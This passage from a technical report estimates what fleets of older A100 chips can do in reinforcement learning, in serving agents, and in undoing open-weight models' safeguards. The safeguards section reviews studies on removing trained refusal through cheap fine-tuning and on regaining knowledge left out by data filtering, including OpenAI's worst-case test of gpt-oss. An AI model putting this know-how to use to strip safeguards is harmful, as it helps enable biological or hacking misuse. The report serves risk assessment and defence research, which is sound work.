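Training can process all of a rollout's tokens at once, as in prefill, but generation has to produce them one at a time. Suppose 256 A100s alternate between generation and training, and each step uses 512 rollouts of 10,000 tokens from DeepSeek-R1. At 30% of the chips' peak throughput, training on these 5 million tokens takes 47 seconds. For generation, the chips could hold ten 16-bit replicas of the model, each using three servers and generating about 51 rollouts. To add one token to each of its rollouts, a replica would have to read about 80% of the experts plus the parts of the model that every token uses, 1.1 TB in total. Even at full memory bandwidth, generating the rollouts would take almost four minutes.

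In practice, the rollouts also differ in length. One with 30,000 tokens would take three times as long, while most of the chips sit idle. Miles can avoid this by splitting the chips into two groups, so that one keeps generating while the other trains on finished rollouts. Some rollouts then come from slightly outdated weights, and the software discards rollouts whose weights are too old.

An A100 falls less far behind an H100 in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training, because much of reinforcement learning is generation, which depends more on memory bandwidth. The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's 16-bit arithmetic rate but only 1.6 times its bandwidth. Generation also suits older chips because it doesn't need one large, tightly connected cluster, since each replica works on its own rollouts.

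The replicas need new weights after each update. A standard broadcast of the weights of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, took 53 seconds on 64 H100 servers. Sending each chip only the part it needs took 7 seconds. Miles can also write just the changed bytes to a shared file system. Few bytes change in each step, largely because most adjustments are too small to change a 16-bit weight. The generating machines could therefore be in another building, as long as they can read the same files. When the training uses adapters, the software sends only those.

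### DeepSeek-R1's training cost in A100-hours

DeepSeek reported the hardware and training time for R1 in the journal *Nature* in 2025. It used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an earlier version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 H800-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to train DeepSeek-V3. Someone who downloads V3's weights does not have to repeat V3's training.

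The equivalent number of A100-hours depends on how much of the time went to generation. The total would be 240,000 A100-hours if all of the time scaled with memory bandwidth, and 470,000 if all of it scaled with 16-bit arithmetic. Assuming that generation took 70% of the time gives about 310,000, or 25 days on 512 A100s. The estimate would be higher if the original run made heavy use of 8-bit arithmetic. Including failed experiments would also raise it, since the published hours cover only the final runs.

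### Reinforcement learning on larger models in 2026

The main test in the Miles report was training GLM-5.2 to work at a computer's command line, updating all 744 billion of its parameters. It used 64 GB300s, half for generation and half for training. The master copy and running averages came to 279 GB for each training chip, too much to keep in its memory, so Miles streamed them from local disks. Each training batch had 64 rollouts of up to 30 turns, and the median step took 263 seconds.

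A thousand such steps would take about 4,700 GB300-hours. An A100 would be roughly eight times slower at both training and generation. For training, it has about an eighth of the 16-bit arithmetic rate. For generation, it has a quarter of the memory bandwidth and would have to read 16-bit weights where the GB300s read 8-bit ones. The same work would take about 37,000 A100-hours, or six days on 256 chips with a good network. The agents' commands would take the same time to run.

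For the largest models, training adapters has so far been more common than full training. When Kimi K3 and the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 came out, the Miles developers prepared recipes that trained only adapters, because full training would not have fit on their cluster. In September 2026 they had not yet added these recipes to the main version of the program.

### Documented training on A100s

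Nvidia researchers showed in a 2021 speed test that A100s can train at this scale. They ran training steps of a dense model with a trillion parameters on 3,072 A100s and reached 52% of the chips' peak rate. But a dense model is easier to train efficiently than a mixture of experts because it does more arithmetic for each byte it sends between chips.

According to the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek also used A100s for reinforcement learning, trying out its method on a 30-billion-parameter model before moving to H800s for the larger R1. Miles supports A100s only with 16-bit arithmetic. Its developers treat Hopper and Blackwell chips as their production hardware and run most of their Nvidia tests on Hopper. The A100 figures in this section for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.2 and the larger models were therefore calculated from runs on other chips.

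## How much computing it takes to undo a model's safeguards

Open-weight models have two main kinds of safeguard. The first is trained refusal, where the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests it is able to answer. The second is absent knowledge, where the developer leaves the relevant data out of training so that the model never learns the material. Companies that host their own models also screen requests and answers with separate programs, but anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave those programs out.

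### Trained refusal and a single A100 server

People have repeatedly undone models' trained refusal with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the defences against this. Developers often report that their defences survive hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers tested them, the best held for only several hundred training steps.

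Fine-tuning for 300 steps at about 30,000 tokens per step uses roughly 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of the text used to train DeepSeek-V3. A server with eight 80 GB A100s has 640 GB of memory, which at 16 bytes per parameter is enough for full-parameter fine-tuning of a model with somewhat under 40 billion parameters. Larger models fit if the owner trains only an adapter. DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, takes up about 150 GB in its 4-bit form. Training an adapter for it on 10 million tokens would need 5.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which eight A100s would finish in 12 minutes at 30% of their peak rate. With software ten times slower, the training would take two hours.

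Most users don't need even that much computing, because anyone can download a model that someone else has already fine-tuned to disable its safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of such open-weight text models.

Some models refuse little even before anyone removes their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on offensive hacking tasks. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them.

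### Absent knowledge in "Deep Ignorance"

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a model resists tampering better if it never learned the dangerous material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on all the data, and others on a version without text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained enough terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. A milder filter used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

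The study's questions tested harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two question formats, and their scores on general tests did not drop.

The team then trained the filtered models on text about the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards the team tested.

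Filtering did not help when the prompt supplied the missing information. The filtered models did well on an open-book test, in which each question came with a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes such text, reduced this weakness, but no combination of defences worked when the team both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks the knowledge but has the right documents can do complex tasks as well as one that has the knowledge.

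Filtering training data also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that these models were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. A model may need little precise knowledge to be offensive, but it can't easily work out specialised scientific facts it has never seen.

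### The same training in A100-hours

Training all the parameters of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or 1.3 × 10¹⁹, operations. An A100 running at 30% of its peak rate would take 37 hours. Training requires 110 GB of memory, so two A100s could hold the model and would finish in about 19 hours. A server with eight would take about five hours.

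A calculation based on the study's own hardware gives a similar figure. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that one such run took about 10 hours on an H200, or $50 at current rental prices. An H200 has about 3.2 times the A100's 16-bit arithmetic rate, so the run is equivalent to about 32 A100-hours.

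Larger models would take more computing, but nobody knows how much more, because the number of tokens needed may also depend on model size. If DeepSeek-R1 lacked knowledge of some subject and 305 million tokens were again enough, full-parameter training would take about 200 A100-hours. A more pessimistic assumption is that the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to the original training data. The 305 million tokens were about 1/1,800 of the filtered models' training data. The same share of DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would be 8.2 billion, which would take 5,400 A100-hours, or 40 hours on the 135 A100s that can hold the model for training.

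Computing is therefore a minor obstacle at any of these sizes, but data and expertise could be much larger ones. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of text, which they say cost over $200,000 to create along with the related tests. They expect someone without such a collection might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble than the harmless stand-in. Maiwald and colleagues' price of $50 also applies only to someone who already has the data, and they add that some actors don't yet have the skill to fine-tune a language model.

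But the size of this obstacle is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues say the link between the effort spent on a dataset and the damage it can do is poorly understood, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether data is a meaningful bottleneck at all.

### Does filtering hold up better in larger models?

A later paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), tested how the effect of filtering training data changes with scale. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and covered models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. At the largest size, the model trained without medical words and phrases predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. When whole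 documents were removed, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with a 30th of the computing.

They also measured how much further training it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one, and compared this with unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Token removal took 13 times as much training to undo as unlearning did, but document removal took only 1.5 times as much. *Deep Ignorance*, which also removed whole documents, found a far larger advantage over unlearning. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different measures of recovery, different unlearning methods and models of different sizes.

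Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which are trained on protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting them, and larger models were affected more. Further training restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 and cost $47 to $79. The same computation would take 42 to 71 A100-hours, so a server with eight A100s could do it in about 5 to 9 hours. The team still had all the data it had removed, so these figures cover only the computing.

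As model size increased, recovery took a smaller share of the original training in Rathi and Radford's models but a larger share in the protein models, at least for sequence prediction. All the models in both studies were less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K3.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing hacking data

In October 2026, Moonshot AI applied data removal to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills. It said it did not want to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

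Moonshot measured the effect of removing the data with an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version without the removal scored 90.5%, and the released model scored 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the same two figures and a score of 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. The new training would therefore have raised the score by about 57 points, and removing the data lowered it by 9.5.

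In outside tests by the company Artificial Analysis, the score on one security benchmark also rose, from 58% for K3 to 95% for K3.1 Pro (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

The effect may have been modest partly because the removal came late. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training data. Hacking also draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to improve. K3.1 Pro has therefore probably had less practice at breaking into software but still has the underlying knowledge, which the models in the 2025 study lacked.

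No published experiment has measured how much computing it would take to regain the lost points. If it took reinforcement learning on the scale of the GLM-5.2 run described earlier, K3 would need roughly 100,000 A100-hours, because it has more active parameters than GLM-5.2. That is thousands of times the computing needed to remove refusal from a mid-sized model, and it would take a large cluster about a week. There may be little reason to try, since DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a smaller open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot.

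### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. OpenAI's researchers played an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Using the company's own reinforcement learning software, they first removed the model's refusals, then tried to raise its abilities in biology and hacking as far as they could.

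The refusal rate fell to nearly zero without hurting general ability. The altered model improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model of the time, on all but one of the company's internal tests. It hardly improved at hacking. The original model had never refused those tasks, and most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. In simulated computer networks, it solved nothing without hints.

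OpenAI calls its internal threshold for serious concern "High". In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that more elaborate agent software might have raised the scores.

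Older chips could supply the assumed budget. At $4 per hour, a million dollars buys 250,000 H100-hours. That equals 400,000 A100-hours if memory bandwidth limits the speed, or 800,000 if arithmetic does. Both figures exceed the estimate of 310,000 for all of DeepSeek-R1's training beyond V3. An owner of 512 A100s would need one to two months. Even with that much computing, the result depended mostly on how good the released model already was. The reassuring conclusion therefore applies only to gpt-oss, and the open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable.

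No equivalent for a 2026 model seems to be public. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. MiniMax has promised to run safety tests before it releases M4's weights, but didn't say in its announcement whether they include retraining the model.

### Can weights resist tampering?

Researchers agree that no existing safeguard is permanent. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of them, so a defence can only make them harder to undo. Researchers disagree about whether a defence can ever make this hard enough to matter.

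The reason for optimism is that defences have improved quickly. Filtering raised resistance more than tenfold in one study, and removing tokens worked much better than removing documents in another. Developers could also combine filtering with other safeguards, or build tamper resistance into the original training instead of adding it at the end. Some researchers are trying to confine dangerous knowledge to a small group of parameters, which the developer could delete before release while keeping the complete model for trusted users.

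Sceptics such as Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. To hold out for a month against someone with one eight-A100 server, a 6.9-billion-parameter model would have to withstand 47 billion tokens of training. That is about 150 times as much as the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood, and nearly a tenth of what it took to train them originally. Defences that survive more training have also tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

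The sceptics' case is stronger because weights can be copied. A defence that stops most users still fails if one capable group undoes it and publishes the new weights, because anyone can then use them. The defence therefore has to deter the best-equipped group willing to share its results, which may have a large cluster, good data and years of experience.

But if data is the bottleneck, the optimists could be right even though computing is cheap. Tamper resistance would then depend on keeping certain information scarce. It would be strongest for specialised knowledge that few people have written down, and much weaker for hacking, where a lot of the skill comes from ordinary programming.

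## How many agents an older fleet could serve

An agent instance is one model-driven process that works on its own task by calling tools over many steps. Ten thousand 80 GB A100s could serve roughly 60,000 active instances at once with DeepSeek V4-Flash, or about 4,000 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both figures are rough. The V4-Flash estimate ranges from 9,000 to 400,000, depending on how good the software is and how many tokens each agent uses.

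### The formulas

The estimate takes three steps:

replicas = usable chips / chips per replica

agents by speed = replicas × tokens per second per replica / average tokens per second per agent

agents by memory = replicas × free memory per replica / cache per agent

The fleet can serve as many agents as its speed or its memory allows, whichever is fewer. For example, suppose all 10,000 chips work, each replica of V4-Flash runs on four of them and produces 1,000 tokens per second, and each agent uses 20 tokens per second. The fleet then has 2,500 replicas, which are fast enough for 125,000 agents. Four A100s have room for the cache of about 44 agents with 100,000 tokens of context each, so memory limits the fleet to about 110,000 agents. With 10,000 tokens of context each, memory would allow about a million agents, and speed would limit the fleet to 125,000.

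An agent can't write faster than its own stream of tokens, and each stream slows down as more agents share the replica. The second formula leaves out this limit because it treats a replica's output as freely divisible. For example, a replica that produces 150 tokens per second for 54 users can't give any of them 20 tokens per second.

### Broken and badly connected chips

A replica needs all its chips at once, so the share of capacity lost to failures is larger than the share of chips that fail. If 5% of the chips have failed at random, only 66% of the eight-chip servers are still complete. An incomplete server can usually hold one four-chip replica of V4-Flash, so the fleet would have about 2,080 replicas instead of 2,500. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs three complete servers, so the same failures would cut its replicas from 416 to 276. The owner can recover much of the loss by moving chips between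 servers.

More chips fail while the fleet runs. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA chip production* cites 268 chip-related failures in 54 days among the 16,384 H100s training Llama 3.1 405B, or one per chip every nine years. It also cites an older cluster of 18,688 Nvidia Titan chips, which had one failure per chip every 2.9 years. At these rates, a fleet of 10,000 chips would have three to nine failures a day. Many would only require a restart, and each would interrupt a single replica.

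Because replicas work independently, an owner could run V4-Flash in 1,250 buildings with one server in each, but would have to keep K3.1 Pro's servers together in groups of three.

### Time spent waiting for tools

An agent's average speed is its writing speed multiplied by the share of time it spends writing. If an agent writes 40 tokens per second but spends half its time waiting for programs to run or web pages to load, it averages 20 tokens per second. Other agents can use the chips while it waits.

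Waiting therefore raises the number of agents the chips are fast enough to serve, but not the number that fit in the chips' memory, because a waiting agent's cache still takes up space. The server can move that cache to its ordinary memory while the agent waits. With 100,000 tokens of context, V4-Flash's cache is about 0.7 GB, which crosses a PCIe link in a fortieth of a second. A server with a terabyte of free ordinary memory could hold the caches of over a thousand waiting agents, so the memory limit is less strict than the formula suggests.

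### Long inputs and reused prefixes

Agents take in far more tokens than they generate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) represents typical agent requests with 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, and longer ones with 128,000.

Much of this input is repeated. At each step, an agent usually sends the model its whole history, including its instructions, its earlier output and the latest tool result. Suppose each step adds 1,250 tokens. After 100 steps the history is 125,000 tokens long, but the model has received 6.3 million input tokens in total. With prefix reuse, the server keeps the KV cache between steps and only has to process the new tokens, at most 125,000 in total.

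The reused text has to match exactly from the beginning, because the keys and values of each token depend on all the tokens before it. An agent program that puts the current time at the top of its prompt loses nearly all the benefit. Agents whose prompts start with the same instructions and tool descriptions can also share one stored copy of that part, which saves memory. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the server also has to save copies of the linear layers' state at the points where it may later resume.

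The next table shows how many output tokens per second four A100s could generate with V4-Flash if arithmetic were the only limit. The figures are based on 65% of the chips' peak rate and leave out attention, which would lower them for long inputs.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Nothing reused | 80% reused |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| 128,000 | 240 | 1,150 |

The 80% is Epoch's assumption for converting AI spending into tokens. An agent that adds a little text at each step should reuse more than that, provided its cache is still in memory when it returns from a tool call. If the server has deleted the cache to make room for other agents, it has to process the whole history again, so running too many agents at once can slow all of them.

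### From an assumed speed to a measured one

The closest measurement is the test of V4-Flash on eight A800s described earlier, which produced 1,232 tokens per second for 16 users. The results, which FriendliAI hosts, give a peak of 1,334. At 1,232 tokens per second per eight chips, 10,000 A100s would produce 1.54 million tokens per second, enough for 77,000 agents at 20 tokens per second each. The test probably included little prefill, since its prompts seem to share text.

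The developer tested no more than 16 users, which is few for eight chips. Epoch's model of serving speed provides a way to estimate the speed with larger batches. For each step, it takes the longer of the arithmetic time and the time to read from memory, then corrects for inefficiency. Epoch fitted the corrections to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips and got 65% of peak arithmetic speed, 30% of peak memory bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step.

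For the A800 test, these corrections predict about 1,850 tokens per second with 16 users and 340 with one. The developer measured 1,232 and 217, roughly two thirds of the prediction in both cases. That is good for a volunteer's patch, since professional engineers had tuned much of the software in Epoch's sample.

The same calculation can be applied to four A100s with 50 users:

1. With speculative decoding, the model checks about six tokens per user in each pass, or 300 in total. Together they need almost every expert, so the chips read about 160 GB.
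2. At 30% of peak bandwidth, with the fixed delay and some time for reading the cache, a pass takes about 74 milliseconds. At two thirds of the predicted speed, it takes 111.
3. Each pass yields about four tokens per user, or 200 in total.

That comes to 1,800 tokens per second, or 36 per user. The first example's assumption of 1,000 tokens per second for four chips is therefore reasonable, though neither figure comes from a direct measurement.

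### Low, middle and high cases

The low case halves the measured speed to allow for real prefill and poorer connections. The middle case uses the measured speed, and the high case uses the calculated one.

| DeepSeek V4-Flash on 10,000 A100s | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable chips | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Chips per replica | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Replicas | 750 | 1,000 | 2,375 |
| Tokens per second per replica | 616 | 1,232 | 1,800 |
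| Tokens per second per agent | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Agents by speed | 9,200 | 62,000 | 430,000 |
| Context per agent (tokens) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Agents by memory | 56,000 | 74,000 | 400,000 |

Speed limits the number of agents in the low and middle cases, and memory limits it in the high case. The share of usable chips matters least, since it varies by a factor of only 1.6. Output per chip varies almost sixfold between the low and high cases, and tokens per agent fivefold.

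For a given model, tokens per agent is still the most important input, because it varies much more in practice than the table shows. Epoch's figures for heavy AI users, discussed below, range from about 12 to 290 tokens per second, averaged over the whole day.

Output per chip could also improve quickly. According to PyTorch, a GB300 running DeepSeek V4-Pro produced five times as much output per second in June 2026 as at the model's release in April, with each user served at the same speed. The gain came from better software and turning on speculative decoding. Fewer engineers work on A100s, but an owner of 10,000 of them would have good reason to hire some.

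### Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 chips

Ten thousand A100s could hold 416 replicas of K3.1 Pro, at 24 chips each. This assumes that its weights take up as much space as Kimi K3's and that someone has written the necessary A100 software. If the weights are stored in 8 bits, each replica would need about 40 chips, and the fleet could hold only 250.

No one has published a test of K3.1 Pro on A100s, so its speed has to be calculated the same way as V4-Flash's. Suppose 12 agents share a three-server replica, with four agents in each stage of the pipeline at any moment. If speculative decoding yields 4.5 tokens per pass, as SGLang assumed for K3, each agent gets about 19 tokens per second and the replica produces about 230. The fleet could then serve 5,000 agents, or 4,000 if only 80% of the chips are usable.

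The low case comes from the user who ran Kimi K3 on 16 H200s and got 147 tokens per second with 54 requests at once. Adjusting for the A100s' lower total bandwidth gives 94 tokens per second per replica, or 39,000 for the whole fleet. That total would be enough for 1,900 agents at 20 tokens per second each, but with 54 requests at once on a replica, each agent would write fewer than two tokens per second.

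In the high case, the A100s reach the full speed that Epoch's corrections predict, and 36 agents share each replica. The fleet would then serve about 15,000 agents at 16 tokens per second each. Memory allows roughly the same number with 100,000 tokens of context, if the chips divide the cache between them.

Switching from V4-Flash to K3.1 Pro reduces the number of agents about fifteenfold, more than changing any other input in the table. An owner would probably use both models, with the larger one for the hardest steps.

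### How many older chips exist

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed estimates of chip numbers, but they are very uncertain for the A100. Its *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* derives sales from Nvidia's revenue and typical prices, starting in 2022, a year and a half after Nvidia began selling the A100. *NVIDIA chip production* covers earlier years, but it estimates the total computing power of each chip generation, which has to be divided by the power of one V100 or A100 to get a number of chips. It makes these estimates by scaling up the mix of chips in known clusters to match Nvidia's revenue.

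| Chip | Estimated number | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 650,000 | in service at the end of 2024, from computing power |
| A100 | 2.6 million | in service at the end of 2024, from computing power |
| A100 and A800 | 1.0 million | sold in 2022 and 2023, from revenue |
| AMD MI250X | 45,000 | sold in 2024 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.25 million | shipped in 2024 and 2025 |
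| H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | sold by October 2025 |
| H20 and H800, for China | 1.6 million | sold from 2023 to October 2025 |
| B200 and B300 | 2.5 million | sold by October 2025 |

For 2022 and 2023, the method based on computing power implies sales of about 2.1 million A100s, twice as many as the method based on revenue. One likely reason is that the computing-power method assumes prices fall by 30% a year, so the same revenue corresponds to more chips. The revenue method is newer and uses Nvidia's comments about which chips it was selling. Adding its estimate for 2022 and 2023 to the roughly 700,000 A100s that the computing-power method implies for 2020 and 2021 gives a total of about 1.7 million sold.

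The counts for newer chips are more reliable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given totals of 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI checked its own figures against these totals.

These figures exclude most smaller data-centre cards. TechInsights, a research firm, counted 3.76 million Nvidia data-centre chips shipped in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023*. Epoch's total for the A100, H100 and their Chinese versions that year is 1.3 million. The rest were probably mostly smaller cards for running models, each of which can hold much less of a large model.

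This report counts Huawei's Ascend 910C as an older accelerator because it lacks hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, but the chip is still in production. Huawei shipped about 600,000 of them in 2025.

Chips that are merely untracked far outnumber old ones. By Epoch AI's measure, which compares peak 8-bit arithmetic, an A100 equals about 0.3 H100s and a B200 about 2.5. All the A100s ever sold equal roughly half a million H100s, while the Hopper and Blackwell chips sold by October 2025 equal more than ten million. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at about 20 million H100 equivalents. The fleet of 10,000 A100s would be less than 0.02% of that.

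### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google together accounted for about 48% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue through 2024, with Microsoft alone at 21%. It gives separate detail for only a few of the remaining buyers, such as xAI, Oracle and Chinese customers as a group.

These shares are based mainly on estimates from 2024, after Nvidia had sold nearly all its A100s. Smaller cloud companies, universities, governments and other firms would have bought more than 800,000 A100s if the shares were similar for that chip. Academic use of the A100 is still high. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 15,327 citations of it in research papers, about the same as a year earlier, while citations of the V100 fell by 34%.

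### Failed, retired and resold chips

How many A100s still work depends mostly on an assumption about their lifespan. Epoch uses an average of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5, the midpoint of estimates from three to more than nine. Applied to the 1.7 million A100s sold, these lifespans give very different numbers for December 2026:

| Average lifespan | A100s still working |
|---|---|
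| 3 years | 0.26 million |
| 5 years | 0.96 million |
| 9 years | 1.7 million |

The lowest figure is implausible. Epoch points out that the failures in its two records weren't necessarily permanent, so chips should last longer than the time between failures suggests. Owners also keep using older chips. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100 Could Remain in Active AI Use Through 2029* reports that CoreWeave, a large cloud company, may run its A100s through 2029, and that demand for V100s has picked up again.

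Data centres replace chips when newer ones would make better use of the space and power, so a retired chip may still work. Resellers then sell the old chips, but nobody publishes a count of these sales. Epoch argues that if chips are resold after three years on average, second-hand ones make up less than a twelfth of the total computing power of Nvidia chips, because the total grows so fast. A twelfth could still be hundreds of thousands of chips.

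Hashrate Index found asking prices from about $7,800 for a refurbished 40 GB A100 to $18,900 for an 80 GB card, as well as a used board with eight A100s for about $14,500, or $1,800 per chip. At these prices, 10,000 chips would cost between $18 million and $189 million, not including servers. The lowest price comes from a single listing, so buying that many chips at that price would be difficult.

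Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025) argued that each new generation of chips lowers what buyers will pay for the previous one. A shortage in 2026 has counteracted this. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. While the shortage lasts, cloud companies have a reason to keep old chips, so fewer should reach the second-hand market.

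### Tokens per joule and per dollar

Newer chips are much more efficient at arithmetic but hardly more efficient at reading memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) observes that improvements in Nvidia's chips have generally come with higher energy use and prices. The table uses Epoch's power ratings and 2026 rental prices from Hashrate Index and Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise*.

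| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power | 400 W | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Bandwidth per watt (GB/s) | 5.1 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Arithmetic per watt in the fastest floating-point format (trillion operations/s) | 0.8 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Rental price per hour | $1.29–3.43 | $2–3 | $5.50–5.80 |
| Bandwidth per dollar of hourly rent (GB/s) | 590–1,580 | 1,120–1,680 | 1,380–1,450 |

An A100 at the low end of the price range provides about as much bandwidth per dollar as a B200, so it is competitive for generating text for a few users at a time. For prefill and large batches, a B200 can do over nine times as much arithmetic per watt as an A100.

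The gap in energy efficiency is large on real servers. The eight A800s running V4-Flash generated 1,232 tokens per second at up to 6,500 watts, or about 0.19 tokens per joule. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt for B200s running the larger V4-Pro, or about 0.5 tokens per joule. V4-Pro has almost four times as many active parameters, so the B200s did about ten times as much work per joule. If their total includes input tokens, which take less energy to process, the real gap is smaller.

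The cost gap is even larger for someone who rents. At the measured speed, an A100 generates about 550,000 tokens per hour, so a million output tokens from V4-Flash cost $2.30 to $6.20. Shan and colleagues calculate $0.156 per million output tokens for V4-Pro on GB300s, based on the cost of owning and running the chips. Even at the faster speed in the high case, rented A100s would cost at least five times as much per token, and they would be running a smaller model.

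Someone who already owns A100s needs to count only their running costs. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the A100s costs about $0.15 per million tokens, close to the full cost on GB300s. It can therefore make sense for owners to keep using old chips that would not be worth renting.

The 10,000 chips are rated at 4 megawatts in total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data centre draws about twice its chips' rated power, so this fleet would need about 8 megawatts, which costs about $7 million a year in electricity. Nvidia's server rating also gives 8 megawatts, before cooling. That is a lot for an ordinary building but little compared with the over 10 gigawatts that the world's AI chips need, according to Epoch's January 2026 data, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

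### What an agent count means

The number of agents is a poor measure of how much work they do. In the middle case, V4-Flash produces 106 billion output tokens a day, and the number of agents this represents depends on how much each one writes.

According to figures collected by Epoch, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and some Apple engineers are allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch converts the Meta figure to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple's limit would buy about 25 million output tokens a day from Kimi K2.6. The fleet could supply 106,000 people who use AI like Meta's average employee, or 4,300 who use it up to Apple's limit. An agent that averages 20 tokens per second around the clock writes 1.7 million tokens a day, which is closer to the Meta average than to Apple's limit.

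These are numbers of people using AI, so they don't show how many workers AI could replace. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* estimates how much energy AI would need to do the work of some fraction of the global workforce. In the middle case, V4-Flash needs about 105 watts per agent for the servers alone, while K3.1 Pro needs about 1,600. An estimate of AI workers per megawatt can therefore change fifteenfold depending on the model, even if the chips stay the same.

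Counting finished tasks avoids some of these problems. If a task takes 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each, the V4-Flash fleet could attempt about 530,000 tasks a day. If it succeeded as often as V4-Flash's July version did on DeepSWE, a little over half the time, it would complete about 290,000. A stronger model would attempt fewer tasks but might complete some that V4-Flash never could, however many times it tried.

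However large the fleet, an agent that averages 20 tokens per second needs almost three hours for the 200,000 tokens of one such task.

People may also have to check the agents' work. If one person can review the output of 20 agents, 62,000 agents need 3,100 reviewers, who would cost far more than the electricity. The owner can avoid most of this expense on tasks that software can check, such as code with good tests. On other tasks, the owner has to accept unchecked mistakes or run fewer agents.

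## Which kinds of misuse need much hardware

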